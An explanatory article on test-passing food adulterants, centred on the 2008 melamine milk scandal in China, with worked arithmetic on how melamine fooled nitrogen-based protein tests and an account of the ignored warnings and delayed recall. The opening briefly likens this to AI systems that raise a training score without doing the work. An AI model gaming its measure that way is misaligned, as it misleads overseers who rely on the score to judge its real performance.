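# Adulterants Designed to Pass Quality Tests: Melamine Milk, Honey Fraud and the Parallel with AI

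## Why are foods judged by stand-in tests, and what is a test-passing adulterant?

Food adulteration is the deliberate lowering of a food's quality for profit, usually by adding something cheap or leaving out something expensive. Most adulterants change how a food looks or tastes, as when dye reddens dull chilli powder or sugar sweetens thin juice. A smaller group is meant to get past laboratory tests. A test-passing adulterant is a cheap substance that a seller chooses or makes so that a food lacking some quality still passes the test for it. The most notorious is melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council, explains that suppliers in China added melamine to diluted milk, which passed because the test measured nitrogen instead of protein. In honey, syrups from rice or sugar beet pass a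 test that detects syrup from maize or cane. Developers of artificial intelligence meet a related difficulty when they train a system to raise a score and the score rises without the system doing the work.

### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when, if ever, the buyer finds out about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying from those the buyer discovers only in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added qualities that the buyer may never discover. Grolleau and Caswell (2005), in *Interaction Between Food Attributes in Markets*, apply these three categories to food under their usual names of search, experience and credence. The colour of a tomato is a search quality. The taste of a wine, an example also used in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics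 of Credence Goods*, is an experience quality because the buyer learns it on opening the bottle. Protein content is a credence quality because someone can eat the same protein bar every day for a year without learning how much protein is in it.

The standard example of a credence good is car repair, where the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair to a customer who can judge neither. Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, credits a 1996 paper by Caswell and Mojduszka with applying the idea to food safety and nutrition, because ordinary consumers cannot practically test for protein or dangerous bacteria. Sheldon also describes how this can affect a market. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad expect the worst and pay accordingly. Producers of better products then cannot recover their higher costs, and eventually only poor products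 are on sale, so honest producers need a believable test at least as much as their customers do.

A quality can move from one category to another. Grolleau and Caswell give the example of a compulsory label, which tells shoppers before they buy that a food was made with genetically modified ingredients, a fact they could never have discovered themselves. An opaque wrapper does the reverse for colour, which the buyer sees only after paying. A laboratory test works like the label. When a certificate travels with the goods, the buyer can compare protein figures before purchase as easily as prices, but still can't observe the protein itself.

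Buyers usually do not test food themselves. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service points out that if the average cost of a test falls as the number of tests rises, one outside laboratory can check the goods of many firms more cheaply than each firm or consumer could. It adds that outside testing is most useful for credence qualities, which customers have no other way to judge. But when a whole trade relies on one standard test method, a seller who learns to pass it can sell to any buyer in that trade.

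### Why a proxy test works on honest food

Testing a food directly for the quality a buyer wants is often slow or expensive, and it may destroy the food. Barzel (1982) gives the example of an orange in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*. A grocer can weigh an orange accurately for almost nothing, but the customer wants juice and flavour, which the skin hides, so the trade uses weight as a proxy. A proxy test measures something easy to check that normally accompanies the quality the buyer wants.

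A proxy can be a farming practice rather than a chemical measurement. Grolleau and Caswell note that inspectors may find it cheaper to check that a farm follows organic rules than to test everything it sells for pesticide residues. A common proxy in the juice trade is the Brix reading, which gives the grams of dissolved sugar per hundred grams of liquid. A torch-sized instrument takes the reading from a few drops. Consumers don't buy orange juice for its Brix number, but a low number is a good sign that somebody has added water.

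To validate a stand-in test, analysts collect samples whose history they know, take the quick reading on each, and measure the quality by a slower, more trustworthy method. If the two results rise and fall together, analysts can set a threshold for the quick reading and use it alone. The correlation is real. For example, the same ripening produces an orange's sugar, acids, pigments and aromas, so juice with a normal sugar level usually has normal levels of the others.

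However, that relation depends on how the samples were produced. Every juice in the validation set came from fruit, and nobody had changed the sugar in any of them while leaving the rest alone. A near-perfect correlation among a thousand genuine juices is therefore no evidence about sugared water, which the analysts never tested, and adding more genuine juices would not help.

Sellers do change the measured property without improving the quality it stands for. *Mechanisms and Health Aspects of Food Adulteration* (Momtaz, Bubli and Khan, 2023), a review of some 170 papers and reports, describes traders who add maize, cane or beet syrups to fruit juice to raise its Brix value and bring its composition close to that of real juice. It also describes how some egg producers mix dye into hens' feed because customers take a deep yellow-orange yolk as a sign of freshness and nourishment. Judging eggs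 by yolk colour fails in the same way as judging juice by Brix. Economists saw this weakness early. Barzel wrote that errors in assessing a commodity permit manipulation and so call for safeguards, and Grolleau and Caswell say proxies can be used only if someone curbs the incentive to cheat.

### The seller's problem

How strong that incentive is comes down to arithmetic. Suppose, with invented prices, that genuine juice costs $1.00 a kilogram and reads 12 degrees Brix, that sugar costs $0.50 a kilogram, and that water is free. Pure sugar counts as 100 on the Brix scale. The buyer accepts anything that reads 10 or more, a little below the typical figure because honest juice varies with the fruit and the season. A seller with no scruples then wants the cheapest kilogram that passes. With J kilograms of juice, S of sugar and the rest water, the problem is to

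minimise 1.00 × J + 0.50 × S, subject to 12 × J + 100 × S ≥ 10.

Customers pay for the fruit content, but in this problem it is mainly an expense to the seller. It helps the seller only by raising the reading, and sugar does that at about a seventeenth of the price per degree.

| One kilogram of "juice" | Cost | Brix reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All juice | $1.00 | 12 | Passes |
| 0.84 kg juice, 0.16 kg water | $0.84 | 10.1 | Passes |
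| 0.50 kg juice, 0.50 kg water | $0.50 | 6 | Fails |
| 0.50 kg juice, 0.46 kg water, 0.04 kg sugar | $0.52 | 10 | Passes |
| 0.90 kg water, 0.10 kg sugar | $0.05 | 10 | Passes |

Two cents' worth of sugar is enough for the half-and-half mixture to pass. The last row is the true solution to the problem as written, and it contains no fruit. In practice nobody would mistake it for juice. Taste, colour and any further tests are extra constraints, and for each one the seller has to add back some fruit or a substitute for another of its properties. The resulting product is about as fake as the checks allow.

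The USDA Economic Research Service notes that quality claims become more reliable as the punishment for fraud and the odds of getting caught go up. A seller who considers penalties adds the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) to the cost of each recipe. A test-passing adulterant is attractive partly because it lowers that chance. The watered juice in the third row fails at the first inspection, while the sugared version fails only if somebody runs a different test.

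In economic theory, a label or certificate works when honest producers profit from obtaining it and it costs everyone else more than it brings in. Grolleau and Caswell take this condition from Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo and apply it to environmental seals. A Brix test meets the condition when making good juice is the only way to get a good reading. Cheap sugar breaks the condition because it lets a cheat get the certificate for two cents.

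### Contamination, dilution and design

Unwanted substances also get into food by accident. Momtaz and colleagues report that detergent sometimes gets into dairy products because a plant rinsed its equipment badly, and that other producers add it on purpose, along with oil and fat, to improve the consistency. Finding detergent therefore does not show whether someone added it deliberately. Nobody chose an accidental contaminant for its effect on a test, so it may raise a reading, lower it or leave it unchanged.

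Crude dilution is deliberate, but it does nothing to hide the added water from the test. Water lowers the Brix reading of juice in proportion to the amount added, so the proxy test catches heavy dilution, as its designers intended. It can still miss a modest amount, as the second row of the table shows, because the threshold has to allow for natural variation in unadulterated juice.

A test-passing adulterant differs from both because the seller chooses it to pass the test, looking for the cheapest thing that produces the reading the buyer will demand. Sellers often combine it with dilution, adding water to increase profit and the adulterant to hide the water. Many deliberate adulterants fall outside the definition. Formalin, which some traders use to keep fish from spoiling, is illicit and harmful, but its purpose is to preserve the fish, not to fake a quality reading. A test-passing adulterant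 also doesn't have to be poisonous. Sugar is an ordinary food, and a customer who buys sugared water as juice has mainly lost money.

### Kinds of test and kinds of error

Laboratories have two broad ways of looking for adulterants. One is a targeted test, which measures a named substance and gives no information about any other. Momtaz and colleagues list the dyes that traders have put into chilli powder, among them Sudan I, Metanil Yellow and Rhodamine B. A laboratory that tests only for Sudan I will report a clean result on powder dyed with Rhodamine B instead. The laboratory can test for more dyes, but a seller who knows which ones it tests for can use a different dye. A positive result is useful in court, however, because the laboratory can name the substance and say how much of it was present.

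A non-targeted test checks whether a sample resembles the genuine product. The laboratory records a broad profile of the sample, such as the light it absorbs across many wavelengths, and a statistical model compares that profile with a library of authentic samples. In principle, this can expose an adulterant that nobody has thought of yet. The result is vaguer, though, because a mismatch may indicate fraud or a genuine product from a region or season that the library lacks.

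Either kind of test can lead to false acceptance, which means passing a product that lacks the quality, or false rejection, which means failing one that has it. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A stricter Brix limit would catch more watered juice but would also reject juice from honest growers after a rainy year. Setting the limit for an adulterant at zero doesn't solve the problem when the substance also occurs naturally. Fish flesh naturally produces a little formaldehyde, and Momtaz and colleagues observe that this makes added formalin hard to detect.

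Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most of the goods are unadulterated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 consignments are adulterated, and a test wrongly accepts 10% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. It stops 45 adulterated consignments and 19 unadulterated ones, so about three in ten rejections fall on producers who did nothing wrong. Laboratories measure the rate of false acceptance on adulterants they know about, so a test that misses 10% of samples containing familiar adulterants may miss nearly all the samples containing a new one that somebody chose because it passes.

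### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, the statistical formulas linking the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates broke down in most developed countries. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the formula that failed worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, turned this into a joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that an observed statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention the law. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's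 1997 wording, which Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart never said this and was not arguing against targets in general, which would have been an odd position for a central bank official. His example also involved no forgery. He attributed much of the breakdown to a rule change that encouraged banks to compete for deposits with better interest rates, which increased the measured amount of money. Food fraud is a narrower case, in which the person who manipulates the measure knows what it stands for and profits from the gap between the two.

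## How did melamine make watered milk pass a protein test?

Watering milk dilutes its protein, so a protein test should catch it. But before September 2008, China's standard test measured only nitrogen, which melamine supplies without adding protein. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) traces the fraud to milk-collecting stations, which gather small farmers' milk and sell it to dairies. Sellers there added melamine to diluted raw milk, and infant formula made from that milk sickened about 294,000 children.

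### From nitrogen to protein

Separating the protein from milk and weighing it is slow, and nitrogen is easier to measure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which all contain nitrogen, while fats and carbohydrates, the other main components of food, contain none. In 1883 Johan Kjeldahl, a chemist at the Carlsberg brewery's laboratory in Copenhagen, published a four-step method for measuring nitrogen that became the food industry's reference.

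1. The analyst heats a weighed sample in concentrated sulfuric acid to around 400 °C, usually with a catalyst. The acid drives off the carbon as carbon dioxide and leaves the nitrogen behind as ammonium sulfate.
2. Sodium hydroxide turns the ammonium into ammonia, which the analyst boils off and catches in a flask of weak acid.
3. The analyst titrates the contents of the flask, adding a strong acid of known concentration drop by drop until an indicator changes colour. The volume of acid shows how much ammonia there was, and so how much nitrogen.
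4. The analyst multiplies the nitrogen by a fixed factor, which for milk is 6.38, and reports the product as crude protein.

The titration measures nitrogen but cannot show which molecules it came from, because the hot acid has destroyed them. The analyst calculates protein by multiplying the amount of nitrogen by a factor chosen for the protein expected in the sample. If protein is 16% nitrogen, each gram of nitrogen corresponds to 100/16 = 6.25 grams of protein. This is the usual factor for meat and eggs and the default for many other foods. Milk protein contains slightly less nitrogen, about 15.7%, so its factor is 6.38. The factor for wheat flour is 5.70.

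For example, 5 grams of milk with 3.1% crude protein contain about 24 milligrams of nitrogen. The indicator changes colour after 17.3 millilitres of acid at a typical strength (0.1 moles per litre).

The Dumas method reaches the same number by burning the sample. The instrument removes the water and carbon dioxide from the combustion gases, converts the nitrogen compounds to pure nitrogen gas and measures the amount. It takes minutes and needs no boiling acid, but the analyst still multiplies the nitrogen figure by 6.25 or 6.38 to estimate protein. Switching from Kjeldahl to Dumas therefore gives no protection against added nitrogen (*FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine*, 2026).

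Neither method is exact even on unadulterated milk. About a twentieth of the nitrogen in cow's milk is in urea and other non-protein compounds, so crude protein is slightly higher than true protein. Dairies can tolerate that error because it is small and fairly steady.

### What one gram of melamine adds

Melamine has the formula C₃H₆N₆. Its six nitrogen atoms make up 84 of the molecule's 126 units of mass, or 66.6%, which is about four times the share in protein. An analyst who applies the milk factor to one gram of it gets

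1 g × 0.666 × 6.38 = 4.25 g of apparent protein.

The same calculation for urea, which is 46.6% nitrogen, gives 2.97 grams. Melamine's full 4.25 grams show up in the result because the hot sulfuric acid used in Kjeldahl digestion breaks apart the ring that holds half of its nitrogen. The method fails to release nitrogen from some other ring-shaped molecules, such as pyridine.

Melamine supplies no protein. Gossner and colleagues note that the body excretes it in urine almost completely unchanged. Cattle can use some simple nitrogen compounds because microbes in their stomachs build protein from them, so researchers once considered melamine as a feed additive. According to *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Breast Milk*, it broke down too slowly and incompletely to be useful even in cattle.

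### Watering a kilogram of milk

The Chinese science writer Fang Zhouzi explained the fraud within days of its exposure in *三聚氰胺是怎么加到牛奶中的* ("How melamine gets into milk"). Fang (2008) gives the national minimum for fresh milk as 2.95 grams of protein per 100 millilitres and says that raw milk usually has a little over 3%. Undiluted milk therefore usually passed by only a small margin, and adding even a little water could make it fail.

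If a seller adds about 190 grams of water to each kilogram of milk with a protein reading of 3.1%, the reading falls to 2.6%. That is 0.35 percentage points below a 2.95% minimum, a gap of 3.5 grams of protein per kilogram. Each gram of melamine reads as 4.25 grams of protein, so closing the gap takes 3.5/4.25 = 0.82 grams of melamine per kilogram.

| One kilogram of | Crude protein from the milk | Apparent protein from melamine | Acid used on a 5 g sample | Reading | Result |
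|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original milk | 31 g | 0 | 17.3 ml | 3.10% | Passes |
| Watered milk | 26 g | 0 | 14.5 ml | 2.60% | Fails |
| Watered milk with 0.82 g melamine | 26 g | 3.5 g | 16.5 ml | 2.95% | Passes |

The analyst sees 16.5 millilitres, exactly what honest milk at 2.95% would need, and cannot know that melamine accounts for two of them.

Without melamine, the seller could have added only about 50 grams of water per kilogram before the milk failed. Melamine allowed nearly four times as much water. Fang put its price at about 12,000 yuan a tonne, so the 0.82 grams cost roughly a hundredth of a yuan.

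Fang states the minimum by volume, but the example works by weight. A litre of milk weighs about 1.03 kilograms, so 2.95 grams of protein per 100 millilitres is only 2.86% by weight. If the standard is by volume, 0.6 grams of melamine would have been enough.

### Does melamine dissolve in milk?

Sources disagree on how well melamine dissolves in water. According to The Financial Express' *China's milk scandal*, melamine is not water-soluble and will not dissolve in milk without another chemical. The Government of Canada's *Draft screening assessment melamine* describes its solubility in water as high. Suchý, Straková and colleagues (2009), in *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed*, call it rather poorly soluble.

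Water at 20 °C dissolves about 3.2 grams of melamine per litre. Table salt is about a hundred times as soluble, but many of the industrial pollutants that environmental regulators assess are less soluble than melamine. The fraud required milk to hold 0.8 grams per litre, a quarter of the limit in water, so the newspaper's claim is wrong at the doses in question.

*Mass-Sensitive Sensing of Melamine in Dairy Products with Molecularly Imprinted Polymers* describes a sensor that detected melamine in water but gave no response in undiluted milk. Experiments showed that this was because melamine readily binds to casein, the main milk protein, and to another protein from cattle. Binding would tend to raise the limit in milk, so it may differ somewhat from the limit in water.

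Melamine's solubility limits how much it can raise the protein reading of milk. At 3.2 grams per litre, it can add at most 3.2 × 4.25 = 13.6 grams of apparent protein to a litre, or 1.36 grams per 100 millilitres. To read 2.95, the mixture still needs about 1.6 grams of protein per 100 millilitres from real milk. Fang did a similar calculation for milk that only just met the standard and concluded that 100 millilitres could take at most 75 millilitres of water, which would make up more than two-fifths of the resulting liquid. The limit applies only to liquids, and Fang points out that someone who mixed melamine into dry powder at a factory could add any amount.

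### Checking the sum against contaminated powder

The most widely quoted melamine measurement from the scandal is 2,563 milligrams per kilogram of powdered formula, which Chinese authorities reported for Sanlu, one of the country's largest makers of milk powder. Each gram of melamine registers as 4.25 grams of protein, so this amount added 10.9 grams of apparent protein per kilogram, raising the powder's protein reading by about one percentage point.

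It takes roughly eight kilograms of liquid milk to make one kilogram of milk powder, and drying leaves the melamine in the powder. If the formula had been only dried milk, 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram would correspond to about 0.3 grams per kilogram of the original liquid, less than half the dose in the worked example. A lower figure is expected because dairies pool milk from many suppliers, some of it unadulterated, and infant formula also contains sugars, oils and other ingredients that dilute the milk solids.

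Some samples contained more melamine. For *A Survey on Occurrence of Melamine and Its Analogues*, Wu, Zhao and Li (2009) of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention tested 111 samples of Sanlu formula from shops and from the homes of sick children. They found melamine in 87, at levels from 118 to 4,700 milligrams per kilogram. The highest level adds two percentage points of apparent protein. They also cite official tests on ordinary milk powder that found up to 6,196 milligrams per kilogram. That corresponds to about 0.8 grams per kilogram of liquid milk, almost exactly the amount in the example. This is far below melamine's solubility limit, so even the most contaminated powder could have come from liquid milk with melamine dissolved in it.

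According to court records reported in Beijing Review's *China Court Upholds Death Sentences in Milk Scandal* (2009), a seller named Geng Jinping supplied Sanlu with more than 900 tonnes of milk containing 434 kilograms of "protein powder", or a little under 0.5 grams per kilogram. If the powder was pure melamine, it raised the protein reading by about 0.2 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate amount of water. This is an average, and Geng may have treated some loads heavily and others hardly at all.

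### A product made for the test

The powder was sometimes a blend rather than pure melamine. Wu and colleagues analysed 56 unlabelled samples of the material that collecting stations had been adding to milk. They found high concentrations of melamine in 31 of them, and a group of 15 averaged about 18% melamine. This fits Xin and Stone's report in *Science* on 28 November 2008 that the investigation pointed to a shared premix, and to an emulsifier that also raised the milk's fat reading.

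An emulsifier keeps fat or fine particles evenly spread through a watery liquid. At 0.8 grams per litre, melamine would stay in the milk without one, so the effect on the fat reading is a more convincing reason to add an emulsifier. Watering milk from 3.1% protein to 2.6% also lowers its fat concentration by about a sixth, and Fang notes that fat and protein were the two nutrients usually listed on Chinese milk packaging. If a seller raised only the protein reading, the milk could still fail on fat.

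Trial evidence supports the idea of a common supply. Zhang Yujun, whose death sentence the Hebei court upheld alongside Geng's, made 775 tonnes of the powder and sold more than 600, according to Beijing Review. China Daily (2009) reports that another defendant, Zhang Yanzhang, bought 230 tons of it, which then went to private milk collectors in four cities in Hebei province. At Geng's average rate, 600 tonnes would treat more than a million tonnes of milk. The collectors didn't need to understand protein analysis, because they could buy the powder and follow the seller's instructions.

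Someone further up did need to understand it. Wang Shiping, a food scientist at China Agricultural University cited in ChinaFile's *Food in China*, argued that neither farmers nor an average technician could have come up with the scheme, because it required familiarity with the Kjeldahl method and the chemistry of possible additives. This is an expert's inference, and it doesn't identify who devised the scheme. Wang may underestimate the average technician, since the principle takes only a few lines of arithmetic, as the calculation above shows. But choosing a substance that also escaped the dairies' other checks took more knowledge.

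Fang says that cheats used urea before they turned to melamine, but urea contains less nitrogen, could give off a smell of ammonia in water, and could be detected with a simple chemical test. Melamine is white and odourless, and in 2008 finding it took an expensive laboratory instrument that separates a sample into its components. The Asian Wall Street Journal's *China milk was tainted for years* (2008) gives a similar history from interviews with farmers in Hebei. For years they had used "protein powder" of uncertain origin to get milk past dairies' quality checks, hiding both added water and the poor feeding of their cows. When the big companies discovered this, some additive makers switched to melamine.

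### Was it factory waste?

Fang also claimed that the "protein essence" sold online was melamine scrap, a residue from melamine factories that is about 70% melamine. Feed makers in China were buying such scrap by 2007, and it would have been cheaper than the refined chemical. But the chemical evidence suggests that the melamine added to the milk was not scrap.

About 23% of scrap typically consists of three impurities closely related to melamine (cyanuric acid, ammeline and ammelide), so there are only about three parts of melamine to one part of these. The average ratio was about 270 to one in the Sanlu formula that Wu and colleagues collected in Gansu province, and more than 370 to one in the 15 powders from collecting stations. Diluting scrap with a harmless filler would not change its three-to-one ratio, so the melamine in these samples must have been fairly pure before anyone blended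 it. Wu and colleagues reach the same view for at least some of the formula. They tested a limited number of powders, so other suppliers may still have used scrap.

### The warning from pet food

The test's weakness was public knowledge more than a year before the milk scandal. In the spring of 2007, dogs and cats in North America developed kidney failure after eating pet food made with ingredients from China. US officials found melamine in ingredients sold as wheat gluten and rice protein concentrate, whose prices depend on their protein content. Both were actually much cheaper wheat flour. The US Food and Drug Administration said producers might have added the melamine deliberately to inflate the protein reading.

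Scientific American's *Protein Pretense*, published later that year, explained that the Kjeldahl and Dumas methods both measure total nitrogen, so any nitrogen-rich chemical could raise the protein reading. Both were nevertheless standard methods of AOAC International, an association that sets rules for chemical analysis. Alternatives existed, but testing laboratories doubted that they were affordable, and the article said nitrogen tests would probably remain dominant. Anyone in the dairy trade who followed the pet food case could have learned that the method used on milk had the same flaw.

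The warning about "any" chemical should be taken literally. Suchý and colleagues, at a Czech veterinary university and a state testing institute, examined two Chinese protein concentrates for animal feed, one from rice and one from peas, with declared protein contents of at least 60% and 45%. The nitrogen test gave high readings, but amino acids, measured separately, accounted for only 10% of the nitrogen in the rice product and 3% in the pea product, compared with almost 60% in ordinary soya and potato concentrates.

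They blamed melamine and cyanuric acid, and found a little over 3 grams of each per kilogram in both products. Those amounts are too small to be the whole explanation. In the rice concentrate, the two chemicals add about 2 percentage points of apparent protein, or 3 after a correction for what the method failed to extract. At a reading of 60%, some 54 points came from nitrogen outside the amino acids. Even if the 40% share of such nitrogen in genuine concentrates is normal for this kind of analysis, about 30 points remain unexplained, ten times what the two chemicals supplied. Most of the false protein in that feed must have come from some other nitrogen compound, which a targeted test for melamine would have missed.

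## Why did nobody stop melamine milk before infants fell ill?

The Chinese dairy industry did not routinely test for melamine in 2008. Li Changjiang, the head of the national quality inspection agency, explained why at a press conference on 17 September (Zhengzhou Daily, 2008). He said China already prohibited toxic chemicals in food, so neither its standards nor the international food code required tests for them. The fraud came to light because infants developed kidney stones. By then several people had complained to companies and officials, some of them years earlier.

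### From small farms to large factories

China's dairy output rose from about 3 million tonnes in 1985 to more than 35 million in 2007, but most farms stayed tiny. In 2006, 81% of the country's roughly 1.57 million dairy farms kept no more than five cows. Xiu and Klein (2010), in *Melamine in milk products in China*, trace the scandal to this mismatch. Multinational investment had helped build a modern processing industry with a few large firms, which bought their milk from millions of poor farmers with little education. The government encouraged the growth but put little emphasis on inspection.

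Collecting stations pooled milk from many farms because a farmer with a few cows could not fill a tanker. Pooling made cheats hard to trace, since an abnormal test result at the factory could come from any farm whose milk was in the tank. Sixth Tone reports that 41 of the 372 stations supplying Sanlu had added melamine. Independent dealers also bought and resold milk. Many big dairies refused to deal with them, but smaller companies without their own farms or stations kept them in business, according to Economic Observer's *The Path to Poison-Free Milk* (2008).

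Dairies were competing for milk but paid farmers little for it. The Cornucopia Institute's *China's Dairy Industry Took Deadly Shortcuts to Growth* (2009), a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, explains that feed prices jumped in 2006 while government controls and fierce competition held milk prices down. Sanlu paid farms less than 7 cents a pint, or about 1 yuan a litre. Some farmers who had borrowed to buy cows slaughtered them, and others watered down their milk. Farmers could not always sell elsewhere. One farmer, whose complaint appears in East Asia Forum, said Sanlu controlled the only milking station in the village.

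Sanlu graded and priced raw milk by a simple protein test, so failing it was expensive. In late 2007 it repeatedly rejected milk from Geng Jinping, the seller whose court records appear in the previous section. According to the police account in Zhengzhou Evening News (2008), Geng had to pour away whole truckloads. After hearing that a chemical could raise the protein reading, he bought a 20-kilogram sack of melamine from an industrial chemicals shop and began mixing it into his milk. The shop's owner later visited twice to offer more. Geng and his brother sold about 3 tonnes of this milk a day, so at the average dose in the court records, one sack would have lasted about two weeks.

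### Who gained from the added water?

If a collector adds 190 kilograms of water to a tonne of milk, as in the earlier example, selling the extra weight at about 1 yuan a kilogram brings in about 190 yuan. Treating the mixture takes just under a kilogram of melamine, which costs about 12 yuan at the price Fang gave. The real profit was probably larger, since 1 yuan is what Sanlu paid farms and a station would have charged more.

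A Chinese journalist quoted by Global Voices (2008) found a much less profitable recipe, in which 500 yuan of additives made milk worth over 2,000 yuan. Enough melamine to treat about 50 tonnes of milk would cost 500 yuan, so the recipe must have included other ingredients, probably to replace fat and other solids as well as protein.

The powder makers made good money too. Prosecutors said that one of them sold over 600 tons for $1 million, according to JURIST's *China trials begin for 6 accused in tainted milk scandal* (2008). That is 11 or 12 yuan a kilogram, roughly Fang's price for melamine itself. But Wu and colleagues reported an average of only about 18% melamine across 15 powders. If this seller's powder was similar, customers paid the price of melamine for a product that was mostly filler.

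The dairies had more mixed incentives. A dairy that bought watered milk paid for the water and then paid again to evaporate it when making powder. But it also got more milk in a tight market, and the melamine stayed in the powder and helped it pass the protein test for finished products. That test had become more important since 2004, when 13 babies died after drinking formula made from starch and sugar. IRGC argues that the strict nutrition rules that followed gave manufacturers a perverse incentive to fake the protein reading, because doing so cost less than using real protein.

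### Complaints from 2005 to July 2008

Jiang Weisuo, an agent for a dairy company in Shaanxi province, complained to regulators and dairies in 2005 and 2006 that competitors were adding unauthorised substances to milk. China Central Television broadcast footage of people doing it. The provincial quality bureau said it could find no evidence of wrongdoing.

The pet food deaths of 2007 alerted regulators to melamine. Testing in that case also followed customers' complaints, as Mace (2009) recounts in *A Case Study of Melamine as a Counterfeit Food Product Additive*. China banned melamine in animal feed in June 2007 but did not start testing milk for it. This may be partly because the industry thought melamine was harmless. IRGC says its use in feed was an open secret, and the few existing studies had found low toxicity in animals and rapid excretion in urine. A 1983 American study had found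 bladder stones in rats at very high doses, but Chinese producers may not have known about it.

Parents began complaining to Sanlu about their infants' discoloured urine in December 2007. The New York Times report *Despite Warnings, China’s Regulators Failed to Stop Tainted Milk* (2008) describes how Wang Yuanping, a father in Zhejiang province, contacted the company in February because he suspected that someone was counterfeiting its formula. His daughter's urine turned thick and yellow when she drank the formula and cleared up when she stopped. Sanlu took a sample, confirmed the product was its own, and refused to disclose the test results, calling them a business secret. Local officials told Wang he would have to pay for expensive tests to prove the formula was bad.

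In May 2008 the national quality agency reported that 99% of dairy companies had passed safety inspections of their infant formula. Sanlu and other leading firms were exempt from mandatory inspection. A product could earn an exemption by passing three government checks in a row, so a product adulterated to pass those checks could become exempt from later ones.

More warnings came in the summer. On 30 June a mother in Hunan province wrote to the agency that a growing number of infants at a local children's hospital had kidney stones, and that all of them had drunk Sanlu formula. She asked for a recall. The agency posted the letter on its website. On 16 July the health bureau in Gansu province reported a similar cluster to the Ministry of Health. When a children's urologist raised the problem on the agency's message board on 24 July, the agency told the doctor to try the health department.

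Journalists had also heard about the cases. Fu Jianfeng, an editor at the newspaper Southern Weekend, later wrote that the paper had found sick children in July but could not publish so close to the Beijing Olympics, which opened on 8 August. Propaganda officials required Chinese publications to get permission before running any article on food safety.

### What did the outside laboratories look for?

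Sanlu paid for outside tests during these months, but they did not identify melamine until 1 August. A targeted test detects only the substances it is designed to measure, so it matters what Sanlu asked the laboratories to test for. *Despite Warnings* says that by March the company had hired private firms to test its powder for "contaminants", but doesn't say which contaminants. A government inquiry later concluded, however, that Sanlu did no testing until June.

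The indictment gives a third version, which Zhu and Cui (2009) describe in *Sanlu ex-boss was aware of tainted milk*. Sanlu formed a team to investigate in March, as complaints increased. By May the team had found a nitrogen-rich non-food chemical but did not know exactly what it was, and sent a report to the chairwoman, Tian Wenhua. In late July Tian ordered a fuller investigation. Sanlu then sent samples from 16 batches to Hebei province's inspection and quarantine bureau, without saying whose they were, and asked for a melamine test, the first such request in Zhu and Cui's account of the indictment. Fifteen contained high levels of melamine.

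The earlier laboratories were therefore probably testing for other things, an inference that the melamine concentrations support. Wu and colleagues used a method that could measure as little as 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, and their least contaminated positive sample contained 118. A competent laboratory testing for melamine would hardly miss a concentration more than 2,000 times that minimum, but one testing only for pesticides or lead could easily report that the same powder was free of them. It's also possible that a laboratory did find something and that Sanlu kept the result to itself, as it did with Wang's.

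The difficulty of identifying melamine does not explain the delay between May and late July. After the pet food scandal, an unknown nitrogen-rich chemical in a protein product should have made anyone in the business suspect melamine. Once Sanlu asked the bureau to test for it, the bureau had a result within days.

### Forty days without a recall

Sanlu's board learned of the result on 2 August. The New Zealand dairy cooperative Fonterra owned 43% of the company and had three seats on the board. Fonterra says that its directors pushed for a public recall and that the other directors overruled them. Sanlu reported the problem that day to the government of Shijiazhuang, its home city, and asked for help controlling press coverage. City officials did not inform the provincial government for more than a month.

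Sanlu and prosecutors gave conflicting accounts of what the company did with its stock. Sanlu claimed it stopped selling the affected powder on 6 August, according to the business magazine Caijing, quoted by China Digital Times. Prosecutors said production never stopped, Shanghai Daily reported. They also said Sanlu sold 47.5 million yuan ($6.9 million) of toxic formula between 2 August and the recall, according to an Associated Press report in the Arizona Daily Star. Tian's guilty plea makes the prosecutors' account more likely, but it doesn't confirm every figure.

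Fonterra kept quiet in public as well. Its chief executive, Andrew Ferrier, told reporters that the company had been waiting for the recall to go through the Chinese system, according to Time's *Tainted-Baby-Milk Scandal in China*. Fonterra informed the New Zealand government on 5 September, and Prime Minister Helen Clark had officials alert Beijing three days later. On 11 September a Shanghai newspaper identified Sanlu by name, and Sanlu announced a recall the same day. Beijing said it had known nothing until September, but Fonterra believed that the central government had known in August.

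### What melamine did to the children

By 1 December 2008, China's Ministry of Health had counted 294,000 cases among 22.4 million children screened, or about 1.3%. Hospitals had admitted 51,900 of them. The ministry had confirmed six deaths, and provinces had reported 11 suspected deaths. The true number of children with stones may be higher, because many had no symptoms. Gossner and colleagues cite a screening of 2,085 children that found stones in 348, only a quarter of whom had symptoms.

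Melamine is not very poisonous in a single dose. The dose that kills half of a group of rats or mice is more than 3 grams per kilogram of body weight. The infants got much smaller amounts, but at every feed. A 5-kilogram baby might drink formula made from about 100 grams of powder a day. At 1,000 milligrams of melamine per kilogram of powder, the median in Wu and colleagues' Sanlu samples, the baby would get 100 milligrams of melamine a day, or 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

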